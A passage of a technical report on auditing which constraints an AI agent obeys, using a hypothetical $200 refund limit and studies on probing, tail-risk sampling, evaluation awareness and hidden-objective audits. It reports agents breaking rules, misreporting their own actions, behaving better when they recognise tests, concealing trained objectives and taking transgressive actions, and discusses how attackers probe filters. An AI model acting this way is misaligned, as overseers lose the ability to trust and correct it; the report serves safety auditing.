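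A rule can also hold because customers happen to be honest. If no refund in the log exceeds the price of the order, the agent may look up every price, or it may accept whatever price the customer gives. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on airline bookings and counted runs in which the agent skipped a required check but still reached the right result. Depending on the model, these made up 8 to 17 percent of the runs that changed a record. For example, a booking made that morning could be cancelled, and some agents accepted the customer's claim about when it was made without checking. A miner that has only the outcomes can't distinguish these agents from careful ones.

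The $200 rule has only slightly better support than the accidental ones. By the formula in the first section, twelve refusals are compatible with a violation rate of up to 22 percent, and the other 988 conversations don't count as trials. The miner also has no baseline, so it treats a refusal the same whether the agent had strong reasons to pay or none.

### Estimating what the agent gave up

With ICRL, the auditor calculates how likely the twelve refusals would have been without a limit. Suppose the auditor assumes that training rewarded satisfied customers, so an agent with no limit would pay 80 percent of such requests. The chance of twelve refusals in a row is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion. If training actually rewarded low costs, so an agent with no limit would pay only 10 percent of the requests, the chance is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent.

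The last column shows the probability of a limit after the twelve refusals, for an auditor who initially put it at 1 in 20.

| Chance of paying one request without a limit | Chance of twelve refusals without a limit | Resulting probability of a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.0000004% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 62% |
| 10% | 28% | 16% |

From the same log, the auditor can therefore be nearly certain of a constraint or considerably doubtful, depending on the assumed reward. In the e^R model, an agent without the constraint pays 80 percent of requests if paying is worth 1.4 points more than refusing, and 10 percent if it is worth 2.2 points less. The auditor can't tell from the twelve refusals which of these values, 3.6 points apart, is right.

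The auditor could learn the reward from records that predate the suspected limit, as Scobee and Sastry did with their walkers. Without such records, the auditor could use the smaller refunds. Suppose the agent pays 95 percent of requests for $50 and 80 percent of requests for $175. If its willingness keeps falling at the same rate (in log-odds), it would pay 67 percent of requests for $230 but only 2 percent of requests for $600, even without a limit. Its refusal to pay $600 is then almost no evidence of a limit. Nearly all the evidence comes from requests slightly above $200, and the log may contain only two or three of those.

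### Asking for refunds

To probe the agent, the auditor plays the customer in 300 conversations instead of waiting for real customers to ask. The auditor requests more than $200 each time and varies the product, reason, tone and language. If the agent never pays, the upper bound on the violation rate falls to 1 percent, averaged over that mix of requests.

An agent that refused all refunds would pass this test too, so each request needs a baseline request with the same story and a smaller amount, such as $150. If the agent refunds $150 for a broken lamp but refuses to refund $250 for an equally broken but more expensive one, the amount probably caused the refusal.

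If the limit is sharp and the agent applies it consistently, binary search finds it to the dollar. The auditor starts with a range from $0, which the agent would pay, to $1,024, which it wouldn't, and halves the range with every request:

- The agent refuses $512 and $256, then pays $128 and $192.
- It refuses $224 and $208, then pays $200.
- It refuses $204, $202 and $201.

After ten requests, $200 is the only limit that fits. Requests from twelve real customers had left a range of 43 possible limits, because none of the customers chose an amount that would narrow the range.

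### When the limit is blurred

A neural network's limit may be gradual. Suppose the agent pays $128 in 97 percent of cases, $192 in 60 percent, $208 in 40 percent, $224 in 23 percent and $256 in 6 percent. Binary search never returns to a range it has ruled out, so one unlucky answer can make the final result wrong. If the agent pays $256 when tested, the search will give a limit of at least $256 regardless of later answers. Here, only about a quarter of searches would end between $192 and $207, but every search would give a limit to the exact dollar. Repeating the search would reveal the problem because the results would differ.

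A blurred limit has no exact location, so the auditor has to choose a payment rate and look for the amount at which the agent pays at that rate. If the rates follow a smooth curve through the figures above, the agent pays half of all requests at $200, 5 percent at $259 and 1 percent at $292. A shop worried about losses would probably care more about the last two figures than the first.

Finding such a point takes many more requests. One simple method is to repeat each amount about 100 times, which usually estimates the payment rate to within 10 percentage points. Ten steps then take about 1,000 requests instead of ten. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives a more efficient algorithm, but with any method the number of requests grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, though only with the logarithm of the range of amounts.

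### When the limit depends on the story

Suppose the agent pays up to $200 for most customers but up to $500 for anyone who mentions a death in the family. A search that uses a story about a broken lamp finds a limit of $200, and one that uses a bereavement finds $500, each correct for its own story. If the auditor varies the story within a single search, the agent's answers may contradict each other, so it is better to keep the story fixed during each search and change it between searches.

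Earlier events in a conversation can also move the limit, much as an agent's history did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models queues of ten items to process. In one type of task, the items were refunds, and the agent needed a manager's approval to pay any above a certain amount, though the task prompt didn't state this rule. The third refund was either an ordinary one or one above that amount that a manager had approved. The seventh was above that amount and had no approval.

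The other two task types, deleting files and removing software packages, had similar exceptions. Across all three types, every model broke the rule more often after a legitimate exception than after an ordinary item. The worst, Nemotron-3.5, broke it in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary item and in 813 after an exception. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. These models are small enough to run on one graphics card, and larger ones may be less affected.

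The result also affects how an auditor should search for a limit. If all ten requests come in one conversation, early refunds may make the agent more willing to pay later ones. Tian and colleagues found that violations became more frequent as the approved amount approached the forbidden one, and a binary search moves the two amounts closer together. The auditor should start a new conversation for every request, then repeat some of the requests after a legitimate exception.

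### The limit in the payment tool

Now suppose the auditor learns that the shop's payment tool rejects every refund above $200. The agent may have no such limit of its own. The results so far still correctly describe the agent and its harness together, but none of them shows what the policy would do by itself. Even ICRL with the right reward has this problem. At 80 percent, it correctly inferred that something ruled out the large refunds, but it could not determine whether the limit came from the policy or the payment tool.

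The tool's record of rejected calls would have exposed the block. Conversations alone can be misleading, as a test case in *LedgerAgent* (2026) shows. A customer wanted a refund to a Mastercard, which the shop's rules did not allow. The model tried to issue the refund anyway, and a check outside the model rejected it. The agent then explained the rule to the customer and sent the refund to the original gift card. Someone who read only the messages to the customer would think the agent had applied the rule itself.

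If the payment tool's record shows rejected calls in nine of the twelve conversations, the agent tried to pay in those nine. The auditor should have counted attempts as violations from the start, in both the log and the 300 test conversations.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, counted such attempts on airline tasks. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, so the researchers added checks to block forbidden changes. The checks rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 runs with GPT-5.2, but not every rejection is a violation. One check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another was right only 5 percent of the time. A fixed limit of $200 avoids this problem because the amount is part of the call.

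The cutoff was also exactly $200 for every story, which suggests that code enforced it, though an agent whose instructions mention $200 might be just as consistent. Asking the agent would not have helped much. In the workplace tasks of *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), agents' own reports were the least reliable part of the record, and one agent described the unauthorized removal of an employee's access as a required step.

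A record without rejected calls would not prove restraint either, because the tool's description may mention the limit and so give the agent no reason to make a call that is bound to fail. To test for restraint, the auditor runs the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the shop where no real money moves, and makes the tool accept any amount. The auditor also deletes the limit from the tool's description and starts every conversation afresh, so that the agent can't learn from earlier rejections. The auditor then repeats the twelve original requests and the 300 invented ones.

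If the agent now pays nine of the twelve, the tool caused the limit. If it attempts none of the 300, the 1 percent bound now applies to the policy. The comparison is decisive because only the block and the agent's knowledge of it have changed. To separate their effects, the auditor can restore the description while the tool still accepts everything.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested agents that studied drug side effects and needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a government database. The agents complied in all 15 runs with an outside check and in none of the 15 without it. They reached the right medical conclusion in all 30 runs, so their conclusions didn't show whether they had complied. The agents also learned from the check what to do, because they asked for approval after it blocked them.

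Written instructions cannot replace this test. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule about where to send refunds even though their prompt stated it. With an outside check, the agent refused the forbidden refund.

### Choosing and combining the methods

| | Specification mining | ICRL | Behavioral probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
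| Data needed | A log with consistent event labels | A log, the reward and the available alternatives | A running copy of the agent |
| Baseline | None | What the assumed reward would lead the agent to do | Matching requests, or other models' replies |
| Form of the answer | Formal rules | A constraint, sometimes with a probability | Violation rates and thresholds |
| Answer for the refund agent | No refund above $187 | A limit with a probability from 16% to over 99.99% | A limit of $200, with violations in at most 1% of cases |
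| Typical error | Rules that nothing tested | False limits that come from a wrong reward | Exceptions in stories or histories that nobody tried |
| Best use | Finding candidates in a large log | Ranking the candidates | Testing a few candidates and locating their limits |

The auditor should first read the tool's settings in the harness, which takes an hour and could have prevented every mistake about the $200 limit. The auditor should then mine the log, including rejected calls, for rules and drop any that the agent never had a chance to break.

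If 60 candidates remain, testing each with 300 requests and their twins would take 36,000 conversations. Ranking the candidates first by how surprising the agent's restraint would be without a limit, under several plausible rewards, might reduce this to ten candidates and 6,000 conversations. The ranking should not be the only criterion. A rule against sending money to a stranger's account is worth testing even if the agent seems to have little reason to break it, because the assumed reward may be wrong and breaking the rule would do a lot of damage.

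The auditor probes last, in the sandbox with the blocks lifted. The probes have to use new requests, since the candidate rules came from the log and need an independent test. Some requests should cover subjects that never appear in the log, because mining can't find rules about those. When the agent breaks a candidate rule, the auditor adds the conversation to the log and mines the log again. The violation serves as the kind of counterexample that Angluin's learner needs, and the next rule may include the exception that the first one missed.

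## How far an audit can rely on a recovered constraint

Suppose the refund agent passes every test. With the payment tool's block removed, it turns down all 300 requests for more than $200, and the auditor reports that the policy itself obeys the limit. The shop now wants to connect the agent to a new payment tool that accepts any amount. This is safe only if the agent keeps refusing large refunds in use, and the auditor's argument for that has four premises:

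1. The tests covered the situations that matter.
2. The agent behaves in use as it did in the tests.
3. The rule that the auditor wrote down is the one at work in the agent.
4. The rule will still hold after the next update.

An auditor who is 90 percent sure of each of the four premises should be about 66 percent sure that all four are true if they are independent, and at least 60 percent sure however they are related. If one of the premises is false, the agent might still refuse large refunds, but the tests would no longer be a good reason to expect it to.

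Developers make similar arguments about much larger risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, based partly on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

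### Cases that the tests miss

In the shop's log, 12 of 1,000 customers asked for more than $200. At that rate, a million conversations a year would include about 12,000 such requests, and the auditor's bound of 1 percent allows up to 120 violations. To lower that limit to one a year, the auditor would need about 36,000 tests with no violations.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may grant the same request later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) by sending 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When it chose at random in the usual way and the researchers repeated each request 10,000 times, 74.0 percent got at least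 one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

A language model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many replies, even rare mistakes can distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to get a harmful reply by mistake alone. Olmo's figure of 17.9 percent suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If the judge wrongly flags harmless replies equally often for every model, these mistakes can explain at most 17.9 percentage points of Llama's 74.0 percent.

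Repeating every request 10,000 times is too expensive for most audits. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves much more often, sample replies from it, and correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of reply x from the real model, q(x) its probability from the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

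(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Suppose the refund agent grants a certain $250 request once in 10,000 replies. An auditor who samples 500 replies has a 95 percent chance of seeing no violation. The auditor can instead sample an unsafe version of the agent that grants the request half the time. That is 5,000 times as often as the real agent, so each grant counts as 1/5,000 of a violation. About 250 grants in 500 replies then count as 0.05 violations, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

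The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely fails in one of the ways the real agent does. Suppose the real agent splits the refund into two payments of $125 in half of its violations, but the unsafe version does this only once in a million replies. The auditor will almost certainly see no split payments and report half the true rate. If one does appear, it counts as 50 violations, and the estimate is about a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the altered model fails often.

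A low rate of harmful replies to one request is also weak evidence that similar requests have low rates. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat too high, but not by enough to explain this difference.

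They then used the spread of these estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one request in 1,000 has a risk above 10 percent, the chance of meeting at least one such request is 63 percent among 1,000 new requests and 99 percent among 5,000. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was probably easy. The researchers appear to have divided the 7,725 rewordings at random. If so, nearly every "new" request was a variant of one they had already measured. Real customers will also ask about things no tester thought of.

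Finding an example of a failure is often easier than estimating its rate, and more useful to a developer who wants to fix it. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, search for examples by combining two versions of the target model, one in its normal state and one with instructions to misbehave. The probability of choosing each next word is proportional to

p(word) · p′(word)^β,

where p is its probability in the normal state, p′ its probability under the instructions, and β the strength of the steering. Suppose "sorry" has a probability of 60 percent normally and 1 percent under the instructions, while "sure" has 20 and 50 percent. With β = 1, "sure" becomes about 17 times as likely as "sorry". A floor rules out words that the normal model would hardly ever use. A second language model plays the user and changes its approach after each round of conversations.

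Skapars and Manino tested four small models for eight behaviors. Their method got higher average ratings for the behavior than ordinary sampling in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. When they tested Qwen3.5-4B for encouraging self-harm, the average rating rose from 51 to 100 percent of the maximum, and the words in its replies were no less probable under the normal model.

One of the eight behaviors, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, was a harmless control. The method got Llama-3.2-3B to compare the chemistry of browning food to the social life of a goblin tribe. A search that can produce this can probably produce almost anything, so its examples show only that a failure is possible. An auditor should send the same user messages to the normal model many times to find out whether the failure ever occurs without steering. Skapars's own summary of *BLOOM-WILT* adds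 that a capable model may recognize some of the scenarios as contrived, and that the search can't reach scenarios that the model playing the user doesn't generate.

The auditor can draw tests from real traffic instead of trying to cover every case, and add extra tests for the most harmful failures. This bounds the average violation rate, which is enough if the shop can tolerate the remaining violations. It isn't enough if one violation would be a disaster or if the mix of requests may change. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small failure probabilities because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more likely.

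### Tests that the model recognizes

Tests drawn from real traffic are also less likely to look like tests. A model's recognition that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness, has already made some results unusable. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to report full results for three families of extreme scenarios, according to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model often wrote that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior in those scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

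Newer models recognize tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internals review transcripts of its automated audits. A judge then counted the transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

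These figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect directly. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In a scenario built to elicit cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

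This result comes from a couple of days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work that out itself. But if the result holds more widely, an auditor whose scenarios all look like tests could underestimate the cheating rate by a factor of five.

Suppose the refund agent recognized 43 percent of the auditor's 300 tests and behaved well in those only because it was being watched. The clean record on the other 171 tests gives a bound of 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent. That increase is small, but it assumes that the agent recognized tests at random. Scenarios with an obvious temptation are probably easier to recognize than routine ones. The remaining tests would then be those in which the agent had the least incentive to break the rule, so they might be very weak evidence that it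 obeys the rule.

Evaluation awareness seems to be far less common in real conversations than in tests. According to the website Noqta, during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic found unspoken signs of it in about 16 percent of tests involving destructive code and 26 percent of coding benchmark prompts, but in under 1 percent of real transcripts that users had agreed to share. The model could therefore behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

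A model's awareness that it is being tested does no harm to an audit if the model behaves the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. An auditor can check for this by running the same requests with and without a line that announces a test, as peralice did. A difference in behavior is a clear warning, but finding none is weaker evidence because the model may have recognized the test without the line. The shop can also compare the test results with its payment records from real customers, which is the most direct check because these customers are not pretending.

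### Whether the auditor found the right rule

Several constraints can fit the same behavior, so an auditor can infer the wrong one even when the tests perfectly match real use. Researchers measure how often auditors find the right one by planting something in a model and having someone else look for it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit run as a game. Chatbot training often uses a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. The researchers trained a chatbot on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

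The chatbot might have learned 47 separate habits, or it might do whatever it believes reward models like. Both explanations fit the training equally well. However, the chatbot started to exploit the other five reward-model errors without being trained to, which supports the broader explanation. It also learned of new errors to exploit from news articles included in the prompt.

The difference matters for constraints too. One of the invented errors was that reward models give lower scores to answers that advise users to see a doctor. An auditor who sees a chatbot avoid such advice might report the constraint "never recommends a doctor". If the chatbot is avoiding whatever reward models score poorly, an article claiming that reward models now give such advice higher scores could remove the constraint.

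Four teams, who knew nothing about the training, then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only send it messages did not. All three found the small set of documents that described the errors. That may have made the game too easy, because the causes of a real model's behavior are usually spread across much more data. Because only one team lacked that access, we also can't tell from the game how much it helped.

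In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and invented citations. They trained four models for each behavior, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

Before training against confession, models that had learned their behavior from example conversations confessed in about 9 percent of tests, and those that had learned it from documents confessed in about 51 percent. The stronger form of that training cut these rates to about 1 and 2 percent, so an auditor who simply asked these models about hidden behaviors would learn almost nothing.

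The investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behavior in about 37 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in over 50 percent using the best tools. The revised paper by Sheshadri and colleagues reports 35.5 and 58.0 percent. The best tools need no access to the model's internals. A helper model writes many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of documents for the target to complete, and the agent reads all the results.

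The 58 percent success rate overstates the agent's accuracy, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. A successful report could therefore contain nine wrong guesses. The average success rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on the success rate of conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

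### From evidence to the right conclusion

Many of the failures happened after a tool had produced useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents often fail to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Having the helper model write the prompts solves much of this problem.

Tools can also distract the agent doing the audit. In one set-up, the agent received summaries of conversations that an automated auditor called Petri had already held with the target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They noticed more often that a model gave in to users' errors (in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but less often that a model protected animals (in 37 runs instead of 60).

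Finally, the agent has to form the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that produced the expected answers to known test cases without solving the problem. A tool that reads internal activity revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation continued. The summaries described this accurately, but agents still reported it as sycophancy.

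An auditor may have a log with enough refusals to infer a rule about bereaved customers, but still miss the rule if they don't think of bereavement. Specification mining can help because it checks every rule of a given form, but only if the event labels include the relevant detail.

The success rates transfer only partly to constraints, because most of the planted behaviors are things the models do rather than things they avoid. A limit becomes visible only when someone asks for the forbidden thing, while a behavior like flattery appears in almost any conversation. The planted behavior closest to a constraint is withholding information from users who might harm animals. The agent found it in 60 of 64 runs using conversation alone, so a limit that produces visible refusals on a familiar subject may be easy to find.

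A less obvious constraint was much harder to find. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, so in effect it avoided criticizing one group of people. The agent rarely found this through conversation alone. It did much better with a tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation, because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. These two behaviors are too few to give a success rate for constraints in general, and a benchmark of planted abstentions would be useful.

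An auditor can reduce the damage from inferring the wrong rule by listing other rules that fit the agent's behavior and testing the cases where their predictions differ. A shop doesn't need to know why its agent refuses large refunds, as long as all the rules that fit the tests predict the same behavior with the shop's customers.

### What access to internals adds

When tests can't separate two rules, an auditor might be able to tell them apart from the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to put these into words. One language model describes the activations in plain text, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description.

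For the refund agent, a description from just before a refusal might mention the amount, a missing receipt or a suspicion that the customer is a tester. Each would support a different explanation of the same reply. The figures on unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 came from this method. Noqta also reports that auditing agents with access to such descriptions identified hidden motives in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for other agents, so most attempts still failed even with the descriptions.

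The descriptions can be wrong even when the reconstruction is accurate. Researchers first train a describing model on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible ones. The reconstruction was nearly as accurate, although 99.3 percent of the resulting statements were implausible. The two models can evidently pass information to each other in false sentences. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it on the model's behavior.

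AuditBench gives similarly mixed results for other internal methods. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. One tool, which altered the models' activations and was intended to make them more honest, reduced the success rate across all models from 35.5 to 22.3 percent, partly because the altered models claimed to have faults they didn't have.

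Sometimes a tool that reads the model's internals helped the agent find an idea it had missed. For one model that argued against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with a tool that splits activations into recognizable features. But it succeeded in 15 when the helper model wrote document openings for the target to complete, so it did not need access to internals.

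Finding a rule inside the network also doesn't prove that the model obeys it. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that its internal activity during these actions indicates awareness that they are transgressive. Someone who looked only at the internal activity might have mistaken this awareness for a constraint.

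### After an update

Every finding so far describes one version of one policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. It also gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. An auditor who had inferred the constraints of Opus 5 would have found some of them stronger and others weaker in Opus 5.5.

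Changes between versions can be much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so at a rate of 48 percent, and GPT-6 Astra at 0 percent. A rate could also rise by that much from one version to the next.

Some limits can change while the network stays the same. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Mythos may answer a request that Fable refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when outside groups tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, a safeguard could pass a request to an older model or, for most of the evaluators, refuse it outright.

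The auditor should repeat the tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards. This is practical because the laborious work of finding the rule is already done. The auditor can use old results to choose the most informative tests, but shouldn't count those results toward the new total.

### Claims that the evidence can support

The strength of an audit's conclusion depends on how many of the four premises it uses. The table shows what each claim about the refund agent would require.

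| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has no hard limit at $200 | One confirmed attempt to pay more |
| It breaks the limit in at most 1% of requests like those in the tests | About 300 clean, independent tests |
| It breaks the limit in at most 1% of requests in use | The same number of tests drawn from real traffic, and good evidence that the agent doesn't treat tests differently |
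| The amount is what causes the refusals | Tests that separate this rule from its rivals |
| The updated agent obeys the limit equally well | New tests of the updated agent |
| The agent always obeys the limit | No finite number of tests is enough |

The claim that a constraint is absent is the easiest to support, because it needs none of the premises. One real violation is enough, even if the tests were atypical or the agent recognized them. The auditor should confirm the violation by reading the conversation and the payment tool's record, since the judge could have reported it by mistake. A confirmed violation rules out only a hard constraint.

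Claims that a constraint is present should include the number of tests, because a violation rate of 0 percent is much weaker evidence after 30 runs than after 3,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

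New evidence can also weaken a conclusion about models that seemed well understood. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It said it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

If the shop needs a guarantee, it should build the refund limit into its new payment tool, however well the agent did in the audit. An engineer can read the few lines of code that reject any refund above $200 and confirm that they apply to every call. The guarantee covers only what the code checks, so an agent could still get around the limit by paying $150 twice, unless the tool adds up all the refunds for an order.

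### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), finds the Act very similar to California's and New York's laws except for its audit provisions.

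The auditor examines the company, checking whether it complies with the Act and assessing its internal controls for doing so. Among other obligations, the developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the bill became law, adds that auditors must look for material gaps and that the public will see a summary of the results.

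An auditor could therefore find that a developer did everything it promised without establishing which constraints its models obey. If the framework promises a certain test before each release, the auditor can check the records to see whether the developer ran it. It is much harder to determine whether the model would behave the same way in use as it did in the test. Readers of the published summary could easily confuse these two questions, so a careful auditor would say which one they had answered.

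The methods in this report could still help with such an audit. When a developer cites tests that found no violations as evidence that a safeguard works, the auditor can ask how many independent tests there were, which version they used, whether anything outside the model blocked violations, and how often the model recognized the tests. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the bill as setting requirements for access, reporting and retaining results. An auditor will need that access because a published average can hide all of these details.

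An annual audit will also lag behind model releases. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The Act's transparency reports keep up better, because developers must publish one before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. These reports summarize the developer's risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Between audits, they may be the only public evidence of whether anyone has repeated the old tests on the new model.

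## Whether recovering constraints helps attackers

Whatever an auditor publishes about a model's limits also reaches people who want to get around them. The worry that constraint recovery helps these people rests on three premises:

1. A recovered constraint shows where the limit ends.
2. Attackers could not easily find this out for themselves.
3. Knowing it makes harm cheaper.

The refund agent makes an exception to its $200 limit for bereaved customers. An auditor could report that it breaks the limit in at most 1 percent of requests, but a dishonest customer could do almost nothing with that figure without knowing which requests those are. A description of the exception would be very useful to them. Whether a finding reveals when the limit doesn't apply therefore depends mostly on how much detail the auditor publishes.

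Recovered constraints can help attackers even if many of them are wrong, because an attacker can check each one with a single request, whereas an auditor needs hundreds of tests to support a claim. If an auditor lists twenty suspected exceptions and only one is real, the list is a poor audit result, but an attacker needs at most twenty tries to find the real one.

Knowing an exception can also let an attacker cause a rare failure reliably, as with the robot that enters Room 12 only when its load is over 20 kg. The people who gain most are those who would never have searched for the exception. Someone who would have spent $100 finding it saves that money, but a thousand others who wouldn't have looked can now use it for free.

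How much harm this causes depends on what other safeguards are in place. If the payment tool rejects refunds above $200, the exception is useless to a thief. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, similarly tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse.

### One gap or the whole boundary

The remaining premise, that attackers could not easily find a gap themselves, is the hardest to judge. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study a simpler version of the question, in which a spammer can send test messages to an account and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer only needs to find a message that gets through and is close to the one they wanted to send, without learning how the filter treats every possible message. Lowd and Meek measure closeness by, for example, the number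 of words changed.

Many spam filters give each word a score and block a message if the total is too high. Even deciding whether a given word could ever change such a filter's result is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet Lowd and Meek prove that a spammer can find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of words. The spammer doesn't have to learn most of the filter, because most of it doesn't affect that message.

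The search was tried on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 tests, depending on the filter and the list of words the simulated spammer could use. More than half of the successful searches ended within 17 percent of the lowest possible cost. The search failed at the start in 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other because the spammer could change only certain parts of a message.

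*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to filters for which either the blocked or the permitted messages form a convex region, one without dents or holes. An attacker still needs only polynomially many tests to find a permitted message that is nearly as close as possible to the one they want to send, while mapping the whole boundary can take exponentially many.

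Suppose an auditor is examining a limit that depends on 20 yes-or-no details of a request. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations of those details, and the limit fails for 1,024 of them.

| Goal | Requests needed |
| --- | --- |
| Find one failure by trying combinations at random | About 1,000 on average |
| Show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,024 combinations fail | About 3,070, with no failures |
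| Find every failure, if the limit fails exactly when ten particular details are present | About 1,000 to find one failure, then 20 more |
| Find every failure, if they follow no pattern | All 1,048,576 |

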